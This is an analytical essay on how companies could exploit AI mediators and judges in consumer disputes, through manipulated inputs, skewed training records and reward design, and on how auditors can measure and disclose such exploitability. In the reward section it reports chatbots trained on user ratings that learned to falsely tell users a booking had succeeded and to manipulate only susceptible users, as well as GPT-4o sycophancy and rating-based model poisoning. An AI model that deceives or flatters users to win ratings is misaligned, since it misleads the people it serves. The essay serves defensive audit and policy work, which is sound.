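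If emotional writing counts against a party in mediation, it would probably hurt customers more often than the marketplace. The marketplace can send the same calm letter every time, while a customer who has waited three weeks for a refund may sound angry. Confident wording could also favour the marketplace. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier research which found that AI judges penalise expressions of uncertainty. An honest customer might write that she thinks the left side stopped working on Tuesday, while a form letter gives the marketplace's version without hedging.

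The 2026 language models mostly ignored claims about what other people prefer, but some cheaper systems did not. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Two were built on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. A claim about what most people prefer changed 26% and 27% of these two models' verdicts, compared with 6% of Qwen's.

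A 2026 language model cost about 37 times as much per judgment as a typed decision model, so a provider might prefer the typed model for $180 disputes. A company could then tell the mediator in every case that most customers accept its offer.

### Evidence on authority

The invented citations in the table changed many verdicts, but not necessarily in favour of the answer that included them. The typed decision models' verdicts shifted against that answer. This may have been sensible, because some citations were absurd, such as one that quoted Nelson Mandela on a bird leaving its nest.

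Labels can sway an AI judge's verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that AI judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's to answers labelled simply as human, and answers labelled as human to answers labelled as a language model's. They also preferred answers dated 2025 to answers dated 1950. In one set of texts, the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 per cent and Gemini's by 4 per cent.

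A company can also supply the rules, such as its terms of sale or a summary of consumer law. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of incorrect legal texts, using 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5 per cent correctly from memory and 97.5 per cent with the real texts. When the researchers altered the texts, for instance by changing the date on which a rule took effect, accuracy fell to 14.0 per cent, although the instructions allowed the model to disregard misleading material.

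The altered texts often misled larger models more. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.8 per cent with them, and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4 per cent. The researchers had designed the changes to mislead, and a person who had only the altered texts would often go wrong too. But Gemini's score fell from 70.5 to 14.0 per cent, so it gave wrong answers to many questions it had answered correctly from memory. If a mediator did the same, a company that misstated the deadline for returning faulty goods could gain in every dispute until someone supplied the correct rule.

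Letting the mediator check the facts might not fully solve this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, an AI judge inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred correctly. It still marked the work as failed after reading a false note from a supposed expert.

### Evidence on stated priorities and delay

Hale and Gratch built a mediator that could see how each side had divided its 100 points and use this to suggest trades. They did not test what happens if a party lies. The sellers in their experiment also had an incentive to be honest that a company does not have, because they earned a bonus for getting what they had said they wanted.

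A company's lies might be hard to detect, because honest people are inconsistent too. When the sellers restated their priorities after the dispute, the correlation with their first answers was only .58.

Delay mainly affects the customer, who may give up or accept less to end the dispute. In *LegalSim* (2025), a simulation of legal tactics, AI litigants could raise the other side's costs by repeatedly requesting documents, and could make settlement offers between requests. Delay and these tactics would work without a mediator, so they put pressure on the other side rather than game the mediator.

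Delay becomes gaming if a company stalls to trigger a helpful proposal. To break one deadlock, Hale and Gratch's mediator proposed two options. In the first, the buyer would post a brief apology and receive a 20 per cent store credit, and the seller would remove or update his review. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund. A seller who had refused any refund might welcome the store credit, but nobody has tested whether parties would learn to stall for such proposals.

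### Parties' strategies in simulated mediations

Simulations let researchers vary a party's whole approach. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play both the parties and the mediator in a system called AgentMediation. They ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real disputes from a database released by China's Supreme People's Court. The mediator proposed a solution, the parties bargained over it for up to five rounds, and the mediation succeeded if everyone accepted the final version.

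With no assigned strategies, 82 per cent of mediations succeeded. Some parties were then assigned to compete, which meant putting their own interests first and showing little concern for the other side's. The success rate fell to 29 per cent when one party competed and to 11 per cent when every party did. With a second language model, the drop for one competing party was smaller, from 71 to 42 per cent.

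A company that refuses to concede anything would therefore lose many settlements, but it might still save money. Suppose the marketplace pays $90 whenever mediation succeeds, and customers give up whenever it fails. At a success rate of 82 per cent, 100 disputes would cost the company $7,380. At 29 per cent, they would cost only $2,610. If those customers instead went to a hearing after a failed mediation and won $180 each, refusing to concede would raise the total from $10,620 to $15,390. The simulations can't show whether refusing would save money, because Chen and colleagues measured neither what happened after a failed mediation nor which side gained from a successful one.

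Agreement also doesn't prove that the outcome was good. When all parties accommodated each other, 97 per cent of mediations succeeded, but satisfaction was 53 out of 100, compared with 61 when all parties collaborated. Chen and colleagues interpret this as surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. The evidence is thin, though, because with the second language model, accommodating parties were slightly more satisfied than parties with no assigned strategy.

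More bargaining rounds made little difference to the results, but delay may still harm real customers, who, unlike simulated ones, lose time with each round. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues let the parties change strategy during a mediation. Among parties that all began by competing, success rose from 18 to 44 per cent with one model, but only from 8 to 9 per cent with the other. None of these parties carried lessons from one dispute to the next, so the experiment did not simulate a repeat player.

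### The same weaknesses in people

Human mediators can fall for many of the same things. Earlier studies cited by Lukassen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting sway human judges as well as AI ones. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) warns that lawyers may start from the answer they want and work backwards to a prompt that gives it, just as they already choose convenient dictionary definitions.

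However, a weakness can be much larger in language models than in people. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* cites a study of moral decisions in which changing the framing shifted 45 per cent of language models' responses and 5 per cent of people's.

Even if an AI mediator were no worse than the average person, its weaknesses would repeat in every case. Suppose a company can try ten changes of wording, and each is equally likely to lower or raise a given mediator's proposals by $5. Across 500 human mediators, the effects of each change nearly cancel out, so the best of the ten would save the company about 34 cents a dispute, or $17,000 over 50,000 disputes. With a single AI mediator, about half of the changes would work in every dispute, and any one of those changes would save $250,000.

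This argument is strong for quirks that differ between mediators, but much weaker for tendencies most people share. If a low opening offer pulls down nearly every human mediator's proposal, a company can exploit that with 500 mediators almost as easily as with one program.

Using several AI systems may not recreate the variety of 500 people either. The typed decision models and the 2026 language models in Lukassen and colleagues' study tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), replacing one AI vote with a majority of five raised a small model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent, because the votes tended to share errors. But a provider that finds a weakness in its mediator may be able to correct it in all later disputes with one update.

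## Choosing cases and shaping what the mediator learns

If a company has learned a mediator's fixed policy, the obvious response is to change the policy. In the $400 example, the company's $260 offer would stop working if the mediator began to endorse only offers of 75 per cent or more, and the company would have to search again. A provider could keep changing the policy by retraining the mediator on recent disputes every few months.

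But the company was a party to all of those disputes and strongly influenced which ones reached the mediator. Even if it can't keep up with changes in the mediator's policy, it can influence the records used to produce the next one.

### Settling the cases that would set a bad example

Selective settlement means choosing which disputes to settle early and which to take through the process, based on how the choice could affect later disputes. It is one form of what Galanter called "playing for rules". In his example, car manufacturers could settle with the dealers who had good facts, so the courts heard a series of cases that favoured the manufacturers.

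Galanter noted that choosing cases to shape the rules has limited reach in court, because few cases involve a disagreement about what the rule is. That limit doesn't apply to a mediator trained on past disputes, because every record slightly affects what it learns, even if nobody in the dispute cared about a rule.

He also assumed that settlements set no precedent, but said this was less true where claimants' lawyers share information, as he had heard they did in car injury cases. Similarly, settling privately hides a strong claim from an AI mediator only if the provider leaves settled disputes out of the training data.

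Each of these settlements looks harmless because the customer gets her full refund without an argument. Any harm falls on later customers.

### Why contested cases are unusual anyway

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the cases which go to trial differ from the ones that settle even if nobody is trying to influence later cases. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model in detail. Each dispute is a point on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard, and the plaintiff wins if it fell short at all. Both sides know the standard, but each can only estimate where the case lies. From those estimates, the plaintiff puts her chance of winning at *P*ₚ and the defendant puts it at *P*_d. They go to trial if

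*P*ₚ − *P*_d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *C* is what a trial costs the two sides together, *S* is what settling costs them, and *J* is the amount at stake.

Errors in the two sides' estimates matter most in close cases. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the standard, she thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower puts her chance at 16 per cent, and the 34-point gap may be enough to cause a trial. If the plaintiff's estimate is two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant's is again one lower, they put her chance at about 2 and 0.1 per cent, and they settle. Trials are therefore mostly close cases. As the estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches one half.

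That result depends on several assumptions. The errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. Both sides have the same amount at stake and care only about the expected amount of money. They always settle if some amount would suit both better than a trial.

A company whose records train the mediator has more at stake in a dispute than the customer does. Suppose that losing a $180 dispute at a hearing also raises the company's later payouts by $180 in total, and that a hearing costs the two sides together $30 more than settling. In one dispute, the customer thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of winning and the company thinks she has a 60 per cent chance. In another, the customer's estimate is 40 per cent and the company's is 10 per cent. If each side had only the $180 at stake, the gap between their estimates would be worth $54 in each dispute. That is more than the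 extra $30 a hearing costs, so both disputes would go to a hearing.

With the extra $180 at stake, the company expects to lose $216 in the first dispute, while the customer expects to win only $162, so they settle. In the second, the customer expects to win $72 and the company expects to lose $36. That $36 difference is still more than $30, so the weak claim goes to a hearing and leaves a record. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win less than half of trials when defendants have more to lose, and Klerman and Lee report partial support for that prediction.

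The prediction of a 50 per cent win rate has less support. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved that it holds in the limit under the original assumptions, but real parties are far from that limit. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 1999) found that the full model fitted four of six types of case.

The evidence that contested cases are unusual is much stronger, but they aren't always unusual in the same way. Klerman and Lee describe a study by Studdert and Mello, in which experts read medical malpractice files and judged whether an error had occurred. Of the claims with an error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Klerman found the opposite in thirteenth-century private criminal prosecutions, when judges for a time took jury verdicts even in cases the parties had settled. Juries found 82 per cent of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and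 37 per cent in the settled ones. In a third study, of injury claims in New York City, settlements and expected trial awards were almost the same.

A provider therefore can't apply a standard correction to its records. It also can't treat a lopsided record as proof that a company planned it, because a company that knows when it is in the wrong will tend to settle those disputes even without a plan.

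### A thousand headphones disputes

Suppose 1,000 customers claim $180 each. On the merits, 500 deserve a full refund and 500 deserve nothing. The marketplace can tell which are which, and it refunds 400 of the deserving customers before mediation. The other 600 disputes go to the mediator, and only 100 of those customers deserve a refund. Even with correct labels, training on these 600 disputes gives the mediator a starting estimate that 17 per cent of claims are valid, when the true figure across all 1,000 is 50 per cent.

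The starting point matters because evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose 75 per cent of customers with a valid claim have a convincing photograph, and so do 25 per cent of customers with an invalid one. The mediator estimates the chance that a claim is valid and proposes that share of $180.

| Customer's evidence | Proposal after training on all 1,000 disputes | Proposal after training on the 600 mediated disputes |
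|---|---|---|
| Convincing photograph | $135 (75% likely to be valid) | $67.50 (37.5%) |
| No convincing photograph | $45 (25%) | $11.25 (6.25%) |

The 17 per cent figure is correct for the disputes the mediator has seen, but it becomes wrong when the company stops the early refunds and sends everyone to mediation. If customers then accept the mediator's proposals, the average payment is about $39 instead of $90.

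Giving those 400 customers early refunds of $180 each cost the company $27,000 more than mediation, which would have cost an average of $112.50 per customer. The company would recover this in 534 disputes. If the provider never corrected the mediator, the company would come out about $2.5 million ahead over its remaining 49,000 disputes.

All of this requires the company to know which claims are strong. If it refunded 400 customers at random, half of the remaining 600 claims would still be valid.

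Retraining could correct the error, because the next batch of records would again contain as many valid claims as invalid ones, but only if the labels are right. If the provider uses the settlements themselves as labels, customers who accepted $67.50 will seem to confirm that their claims were worth $67.50. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse predictions that change what they predict. In their worst case, the sample deceptively confirms the predictions while the wider population contradicts them. They conclude that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

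### Which mediators would inherit the error

A mediator that works only from general instructions, like Hale and Gratch's, would not inherit the skew in the records. Neither would one that applies written rules to the evidence, although a provider could still use skewed records to choose one of its settings, such as when it steps in.

Software trained on the results of mediated disputes would inherit the error. So would software that looks up similar past disputes and proposes a typical amount, even if nobody retrains its language model.

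In the example, a mediator that separately estimates how common valid claims are and how much a photograph proves would get only the first estimate wrong, because photographs are still three times as common among valid claims as among invalid ones. The provider could correct the record by counting each strong dispute five times, but only if it knew how many the company had settled.

This repair fails if the company chooses whom to refund based on their evidence. Suppose it refunds all 375 deserving customers who have a convincing photograph, and 25 who don't. The only photographs left in the record then belong to customers with invalid claims, so the mediator learns to treat a convincing photograph as a sign of an invalid claim. Counting each remaining strong dispute five times doesn't help, because none of them has a photograph.

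*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that training on incomplete results can lead to the worst possible outcome. Earlier work had shown that a model repeatedly retrained on the people it affects will settle down if their behaviour changes only slightly when the model does. That work assumed that the trainer sees everyone's results, but a lender, for example, finds out who repays only among the people it lends to.

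In the proof, nine in ten applicants have a feature value of −1, one in ten has +1, and all of them would repay. The model has a single weight for the feature, between zero and some maximum. If the model is trained on everyone's results, the best weight is zero. But a model with any positive weight accepts only the applicants with +1. It is then trained only on their results, and because they all repay, the weight moves to the maximum, even though nobody has reacted to the model or tried to mislead it.

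The lender is missing some results because of its own decisions, but in mediation a party can hide results, and it can choose the ones whose absence helps it most.

### Rewarding agreement, speed or satisfaction

The provider also has to decide what the mediator should learn to achieve. Establishing the merits of a dispute is expensive, but the software can easily record whether the parties agreed, how long they took and how they rated the experience. A provider might train the mediator to maximise something like

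*R* = *a* × agreement − *b* × time + *c* × satisfaction

where *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that the provider chooses. Nothing in this formula depends on who was right.

Suppose a company has offered $100 on a valid claim for $180. The mediator can press the company to pay more or press the customer to accept. If companies agree 20 per cent of the time when pressed and customers agree 60 per cent of the time, a mediator rewarded for agreements will learn to press customers, although nobody told it to favour companies.

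A company that knew the mediator was retrained on past disputes could spend a few hundred of them refusing every suggestion that it pay more. It would lose some settlements, but the retrained mediator would stop making those suggestions. A customer who refused just as firmly would affect only her own dispute and one of the 50,000 records used for retraining.

Human mediators can have the same incentive. Hale and Gratch paid theirs a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties reached an agreement, and no bonus if someone walked out. The bonus grew with the deal's joint gains, which also don't reflect the merits of the dispute.

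A chatbot trained to get good ratings may learn to deceive or manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users who heard about the failure tended to give bad ratings. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. The users couldn't see the tool, so they were satisfied. A customer in mediation can't see what a hearing would have awarded her, so her satisfaction is equally poor evidence that she got a fair deal.

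In another setting, only 2 per cent of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise them from hints in their background and behaved normally with everyone else. A mediator could likewise learn to press only customers who sound unsure of their rights. Filtering the training data with a second AI system helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Williams and colleagues used a small model and designed the feedback to be exploitable, so their results are evidence that such training can produce manipulation, but not of how often it does.

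A milder problem arose with real users in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o overly agreeable. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the changes together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's agreeableness. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

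A party could also rate mediations strategically. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single user with no special access changed a model for all its users by prompting it and then rating its answers. The changes lasted and included false facts and less secure code. Nobody has reported this with a mediator, but a company that rates 50,000 mediations would have far more influence than that one user.

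Honest ratings can also mislead. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot for breaking its own safety rules.

It may be possible to design training that removes the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the other raters do. A weaker version allows a small gain. But the definition only covers false ratings, and a company that settles its worst disputes early doesn't need to give false ratings. The paper's method is also designed to maximise average welfare when the raters are representative of the population, which isn't the same as giving each party what the merits support.

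### What the American Arbitration Association has published

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator learned from more than 1,500 past construction awards. These may differ from construction disputes in general, because disputes that the parties settle or drop don't normally end in an award. But awards include the arbitrator's reasons, and software that learns from them may pick up how arbitrators reason more than how often claimants win. The association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) stresses this reasoning and adds that the developers refined the software with examples labelled by experts. None of this shows that anyone has manipulated the software.

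The July 2026 release also lets users give the AI assistant's responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The American Arbitration Association says this will help it improve the responses. In its release notes, it doesn't explain how or connect the ratings to the part of the software that drafts awards. Using ratings to find broken answers is much less risky than using them as a reward in training.

### Safeguards for the training data

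A provider can limit how much weight one company's disputes carry in training. Suppose it trains one mediator on 50,000 disputes from the marketplace and 100 from each of 100 small sellers. The marketplace supplies 83 per cent of the records. If the provider gives every company equal weight, the marketplace's share falls to about 1 per cent, and its habits should have much less effect on how the mediator treats the small sellers' customers.

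Weighting by party doesn't correct a single company's record. In the 1,000-dispute example, giving all 600 records less weight leaves the share of valid claims at 17 per cent. Equal weights also discard much of what the provider knows about the company with the most customers, and a company could try to get around them by filing through subsidiaries.

Including settled disputes deals with the problem more directly. The provider could require companies to register each complaint when the customer first makes it, and to report how it ended. If companies had to register disputes only when mediation began, they could settle the strong claims first and never register them. The provider also shouldn't treat the amount paid as a measure of how strong the claim was, because some companies refund bad claims out of goodwill, and some customers accept $90 for a claim worth $180.

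Even a bare count of settled disputes is useful. If the provider knows that the marketplace settled 400 of the 1,000 disputes but not which ones, it can work out that between 10 and 50 per cent of all claims were valid. The provider can then see how much a mediator's starting estimate of 17 per cent depends on an assumption about the missing disputes.

Valdrighi and colleagues use the same idea. Where a result is missing, their method trains against the worst case within known limits, which it narrows using results from similar people. In a simulation of lending, this method came closer than the others they tested to what a lender would have learned from everyone's results. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped. The method requires knowing how fast the chance of repayment changes between similar applicants. This can't be worked out from accepted applicants alone, so in one version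 they estimated it from a small group accepted at random.

The equivalent for a mediator would be to have independent reviewers judge the merits of a random sample of settled disputes. If reviewers read 50 of the marketplace's 400 settled files and find that all 50 customers deserved a refund, the provider can be 95 per cent confident that at least 94 per cent of the 400 did. That raises the lower limit for the share of valid claims from 10 to about 48 per cent.

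Studdert and Mello's experts did much the same with malpractice files, so the method is practical where files are good enough. For a $180 dispute, the file may contain little more than the company's refusal and a form. Reviewers would also need the customer's messages and photographs, and they should judge the merits of each case before they learn what the company paid.

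## What audits can detect

Providers can audit their mediator to look for weaknesses before a company finds them. An audit tests the mediator on disputes that the auditors choose or invent. Auditors who invent a dispute know what each side is owed, and they can change one detail while keeping everything else the same.

### What to measure

The most useful number for this purpose is the mediator's exploitability. Let *V*(*c*, *π*) be the company's average payoff per dispute when it behaves in way *c* towards a mediator with policy *π*, with payments counted as negative. With *c*₀ again as good-faith conduct, exploitability is

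*E*(*π*) = max *V*(*c*, *π*) − *V*(*c*₀, *π*)

where the maximum is over every way the company could behave. In the $400 example, it is −$260 − (−$320), or $60 a dispute.

Auditors have to decide what counts as good faith. If they used companies' usual conduct as the baseline, they might measure zero exploitability in the example, because companies were already offering $260. They also have to decide what the company may do. If they allow forged documents, almost any mediator will look exploitable.

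The formula leaves out how many disputes a company needs to learn from. A company might learn to extract the $60 from one mediator after seven disputes and from another only after 40,000, and the second mediator would be a problem only with the very largest companies. An audit should therefore report how many disputes the learning took as well as how much the company gained.

Auditors also need a correct answer for each dispute to compare the results with. When Chen and colleagues simulated mediations, they compared the points of contention and legal grounds that the mediator identified with lists from human experts. Those lists help check the mediator's reasoning, but they don't give a correct dollar amount. To detect a $60 shortfall, auditors need disputes where experts agree on the amount, so they will learn less about close cases.

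### Swapping the parties

In the simplest test, an auditor gives the mediator the same dispute twice, swapping the parties' names the second time. If the proposals differ by more than chance would explain, the mediator is responding to who the parties are.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used names in a similar way to test language models, and collected 1.9 billion data points. Larger models were more biased, but training models to follow instructions reduced the bias. Invented texts showed the same biases as natural ones, which is encouraging for auditors who have to invent disputes. Hale and Gratch warn that language models may take an overly Western perspective, so auditors should include names from different cultures.

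Swapping roles is harder, because the dispute has to make sense in both directions. Suppose the customer claims $400 from the company in one version, and the company claims $400 from the customer in the other, with equally strong evidence. If the mediator proposes that the company pay $250 in the first version, it should propose that the customer pay $250 in the second. The test doesn't work where the law gives customers rights that companies don't have.

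A role swap can reveal a preference for whoever brings the claim, which a name swap would miss. *DRAssist* (2025) found that all the language models it tested on disputes over internet domain names were biased towards picking the complainant as the stronger party.

Averages can hide a bias. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had language models choose between two options in a simple game. In one version, the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either option, and Gemma 4 chose the one listed first in all 1,440 replies. Each option was listed first half the time, so each was chosen half the time. Anyone who saw only the totals might have thought the model was choosing at random.

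The mediator in the $400 example would pass a swap test because its 65 per cent cut-off applies equally to everyone. A company can still profit from the cut-off.

### Rewriting the submissions

Auditors can also rewrite each side's messages without changing the facts, as Priest did with consumer complaints. This shows whether the mediator responds to polish, confidence or signs of education. They should submit some messages twice unchanged to see how much the proposals vary by chance.

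Auditors need to compare what a mediator tells customers as well as the amounts it proposes, because it might propose $320 to each of two customers but tell only one that her case is weak. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compared the answers that eight language models selected with the reasons they wrote. In 34.2 per cent of 7,959 responses, either the answer or the reasons showed bias, but not both, so auditors who check only one can miss many biased responses.

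The same paper shows why auditors should spread their test cases widely. With 200 test cases, a concentrated sample gave an average error of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample.

This test covers only the rewrites the auditors thought of, and an average can again mislead. If 35 styles have no effect and a thirty-sixth lowers payments by $18, the average reduction is 50 cents. Auditors might dismiss that as trivial, but a company could use the thirty-sixth style in every dispute.

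### Changing only the opening offer

The next test varies only the company's first offer, perhaps from nothing to $400 in steps of $20, and keeps the claim, the evidence and the messages the same. The results show whether the mediator's proposals follow the offer and whether the mediator has a cut-off.

This test would expose the mediator in the $400 example if the auditors compared its response with the merits of the claim. They would see it endorse $260 for a claim worth $320. If they checked only that it treated equal offers equally, the mediator would pass. The test can't show how the mediator responds to anything the company does after its opening offer.

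### How a mediator can pass all three tests

Suppose a better mediator proposes the correct $320 regardless of the parties' names, wording and opening offers. The company could depart from good-faith conduct in twelve other ways, none of which has any effect on its own. But three particular departures in the same dispute lower the proposal to $260.

| What changes | Mediator's proposal |
|---|---|
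| The parties' names | $320 |
| The wording | $320 |
| The opening offer | $320 |
| Any one of the twelve other departures | $320 |
| Several departures, including the three that matter | $260 |

Auditors who change one thing at a time will never see the last result, because it requires three departures together. A company that tosses a coin for each of the twelve departures will include all three in one dispute out of eight on average. It can then repeat the whole combination without working out which three mattered.

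A real negotiation has many more combinations because the company can respond to what the mediator has said. With ten options at each of five turns, there are 100,000 possible sequences. Auditors can't check them all by hand, but they can use a program that searches as a company would.

### Letting a simulated company adapt

The auditors first freeze the mediator so that its policy can't change during the test. They invent several thousand disputes with known merits. Language models play the customers, and a learning program plays the company. After each dispute, the program receives the amount the company paid and adjusts its conduct to reduce future payments. When it stops improving, the auditors turn off the learning, run the program on new disputes and compare its payments with those of a good-faith company.

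Strategies need to be tested on new disputes because some do well by luck. Suppose a program tries 100 strategies in 100 disputes each, and payments have a standard deviation of $100. Even if all the strategies are equally good, the one with the best results will appear to save about $25 a dispute.

The auditors should also run the program without the mediator, so they can subtract whatever the program saves by negotiating directly with the simulated customers.

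The simulated customers may be the weakest part of the test. If they follow a mediator's advice more readily than real people do, the audit will overstate what a company could gain.

### Why finding nothing proves little

The audit gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the simulated company finds a way to save $60, exploitability under the test's conditions is at least $60. If it finds nothing, a company with more disputes, a better learning method or more freedom to vary its conduct might still succeed.

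Suppose the program tries 3,000 random combinations of departures and none of them works. If the mediator's replies don't vary by chance, the auditors can be 95 per cent confident that at most about one in a thousand of all combinations would work. The company needs only one that works, and this limit still allows for about four if there are twelve possible departures, or about a billion if there are 40.

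The choice of program to play the company can make a large difference to an audit. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested AI buyers against a simulated seller who begged for a better price. A fairly small model earned an average reward of −0.02 before training and 0.70 after it. GPT-5.4, the strongest commercial model in the comparison, earned 0.38 without this training, although it reached a deal 89 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the trained model. Auditors who only told a leading model to play a tough company could therefore miss much of what a trained model would gain.

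Auditors can check their method by planting a weakness, such as a 65 per cent cut-off, in a copy of the mediator. If the simulated company doesn't find the $60 there, its failure to find anything in the real mediator is very weak evidence that the real mediator has no weaknesses.

### Adaptive opponents in games

AI researchers already test how easily game-playing systems can be exploited. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that freezes one player's policy and trains an opponent against it until the opponent stops improving. The opponent's success rate is used to estimate how exploitable the policy is. A policy trained alone was easier to exploit than almost all those trained against other players. The researchers also had people try to exploit the policies, which is sensible because people may think of tactics that a program would miss.

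*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied the method to Solly, an AI system that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained against an early version of Solly earned about 1.0 units per round, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. Solly had probably become harder to exploit, but the estimate would also have fallen if its remaining weaknesses were too subtle for those opponents to find.

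*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) uses games that are closer to negotiation. In one, two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins, which may be worth more to one player than to the other. Both do well over time if they cooperate, but each can gain in the short run by being greedy. Agents that learned only to increase their own payoff could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a language model from OpenAI, which was too cooperative when it ran with little reasoning. The same kind of agent couldn't exploit agents that Piche and colleagues had trained to cooperate without tolerating greed. This failure is more informative because the method had been able to find a weakness in GPT-OSS-120B.

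However, the defence doesn't transfer easily to mediation. A player can stop cooperating with a greedy opponent, but a mediator that turned against one party would no longer be neutral.

Foster's game shows how much an opponent can gain from predictable choices. One player tries to match the other's choice, and the other tries to avoid a match. In theory, the first player should choose each option half the time, even if one of them carries a much larger prize. When Foster made one prize four times as large as the next biggest, six language models playing as the first player chose that option in 95 to 99.7 per cent of their replies. With a base prize of $10, the opponent would earn $15 on average against a player who followed the theory. Against these models, the opponent could earn between $19.50 and $19.97 on average by always avoiding the match, a gain of 30 to 33 per cent.

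Most of the models remained exploitable even when they could draw random numbers to help them choose. Foster also points out that if such a weakness persists, what an opponent learns from one copy of a model could help it against other copies.

In all these studies, the frozen system was a player with its own interests rather than a neutral party. Nobody seems to have published such a test on an AI mediator.

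### Who should run an audit

A consumer group could test a mediator by filing real disputes, but that would be slow, and the company on the other side would have to take part. Testing with a simulated company requires thousands of private runs on a frozen copy of the mediator, which only the provider can allow.

The provider has the best access, but it may not look very hard if it depends on companies for its business. Independent auditors would be more credible. If they could read the mediator's instructions, they could look for cut-offs directly and might find weaknesses that a company would take years to discover. Companies that use the mediator shouldn't run the audit, since they could keep what they learned.

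If a person checks the software's output, the audit should test that person too. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that people who review a machine's recommendations tend to accept even those that may be wrong. Auditors could put known errors into some draft awards and count how many of those errors the human arbitrators correct.

One language model can also check another's judgments, which is cheaper than having people do it. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), an AI judge was right 80.5 per cent of the time across four kinds of bias. Accuracy rose to 82.4 per cent with the best single AI auditor, and to 88.4 per cent with an auditor matched to each kind of bias. A model's own resistance to bias did not predict how well it corrected another model. Matching the auditor to the bias requires knowing which bias to look for, and a company may have found one that nobody else has noticed.

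### Publishing an audit safely

An audit report that described a successful strategy for exploiting a mediator would save companies from searching for one. Even a report that gave only the size of the advantage would show them how much a successful search could be worth. But if auditors publish nothing, customers and regulators can't compare providers, while a large company can still run its own search.

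Auditors could publish the exploitability they measured, the software version, the number of simulated disputes and the general kinds of conduct they allowed, but give the successful strategies only to the provider and perhaps a regulator. Security researchers often handle flaws in ordinary software similarly. They tell the maker first and publish the details after a fix or a deadline, because without a deadline the maker might never fix the flaw.

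Auditors may need to take extra care when disclosing strategies that exploit AI mediators, because several providers could build on the same language model. A strategy that no longer works on one mediator might still work on another, so auditors should check the others before releasing any details.

Auditors should keep the test disputes private, or a provider could train its mediator to do well on those disputes without making it harder to exploit.

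### What the American Arbitration Association tests

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Governance at the AAA* lists principles for its AI systems, including fair and unbiased outcomes, consistency under varied conditions and proactive monitoring. The association wrote in February 2026 that it evaluates the AI arbitrator's performance for reliability and potential bias (American Arbitration Association, *AI Arbitrator: Guardrails and Oversight*).

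In the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* (March 2026), Diana Didia, the association's chief information and innovation officer, describes continuously scoring the software's performance and monitoring it for decline. She also says that operators need to retest their systems when the underlying models change. Retesting matters for exploitability because an upgrade could remove an old weakness and add a new one.

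Monitoring for decline should catch an update that makes the software's summaries worse, but it would not reveal a weakness present from the start, since performance would look steady. Showing parties summaries they can correct also has a drawback, because it gives a frequent user a more detailed record of how the software interprets a case.

None of these three documents gives test results or mentions a party that adapts to the software. According to Gorer, the association expects the AI arbitrator to save 20 to 25 per cent of the time and 35 to 45 per cent of the cost of an ordinary documents-only arbitration. If the association also published figures for bias and exploitability, outsiders could judge what the testing has achieved.

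### European rules

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of "high-risk" systems extra duties, including risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before the system goes on the market, according to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026). Point 8(a) of the act's Annex III covers software that helps courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to facts. It also covers software that dispute resolution bodies use in a similar way, but a recital limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties.

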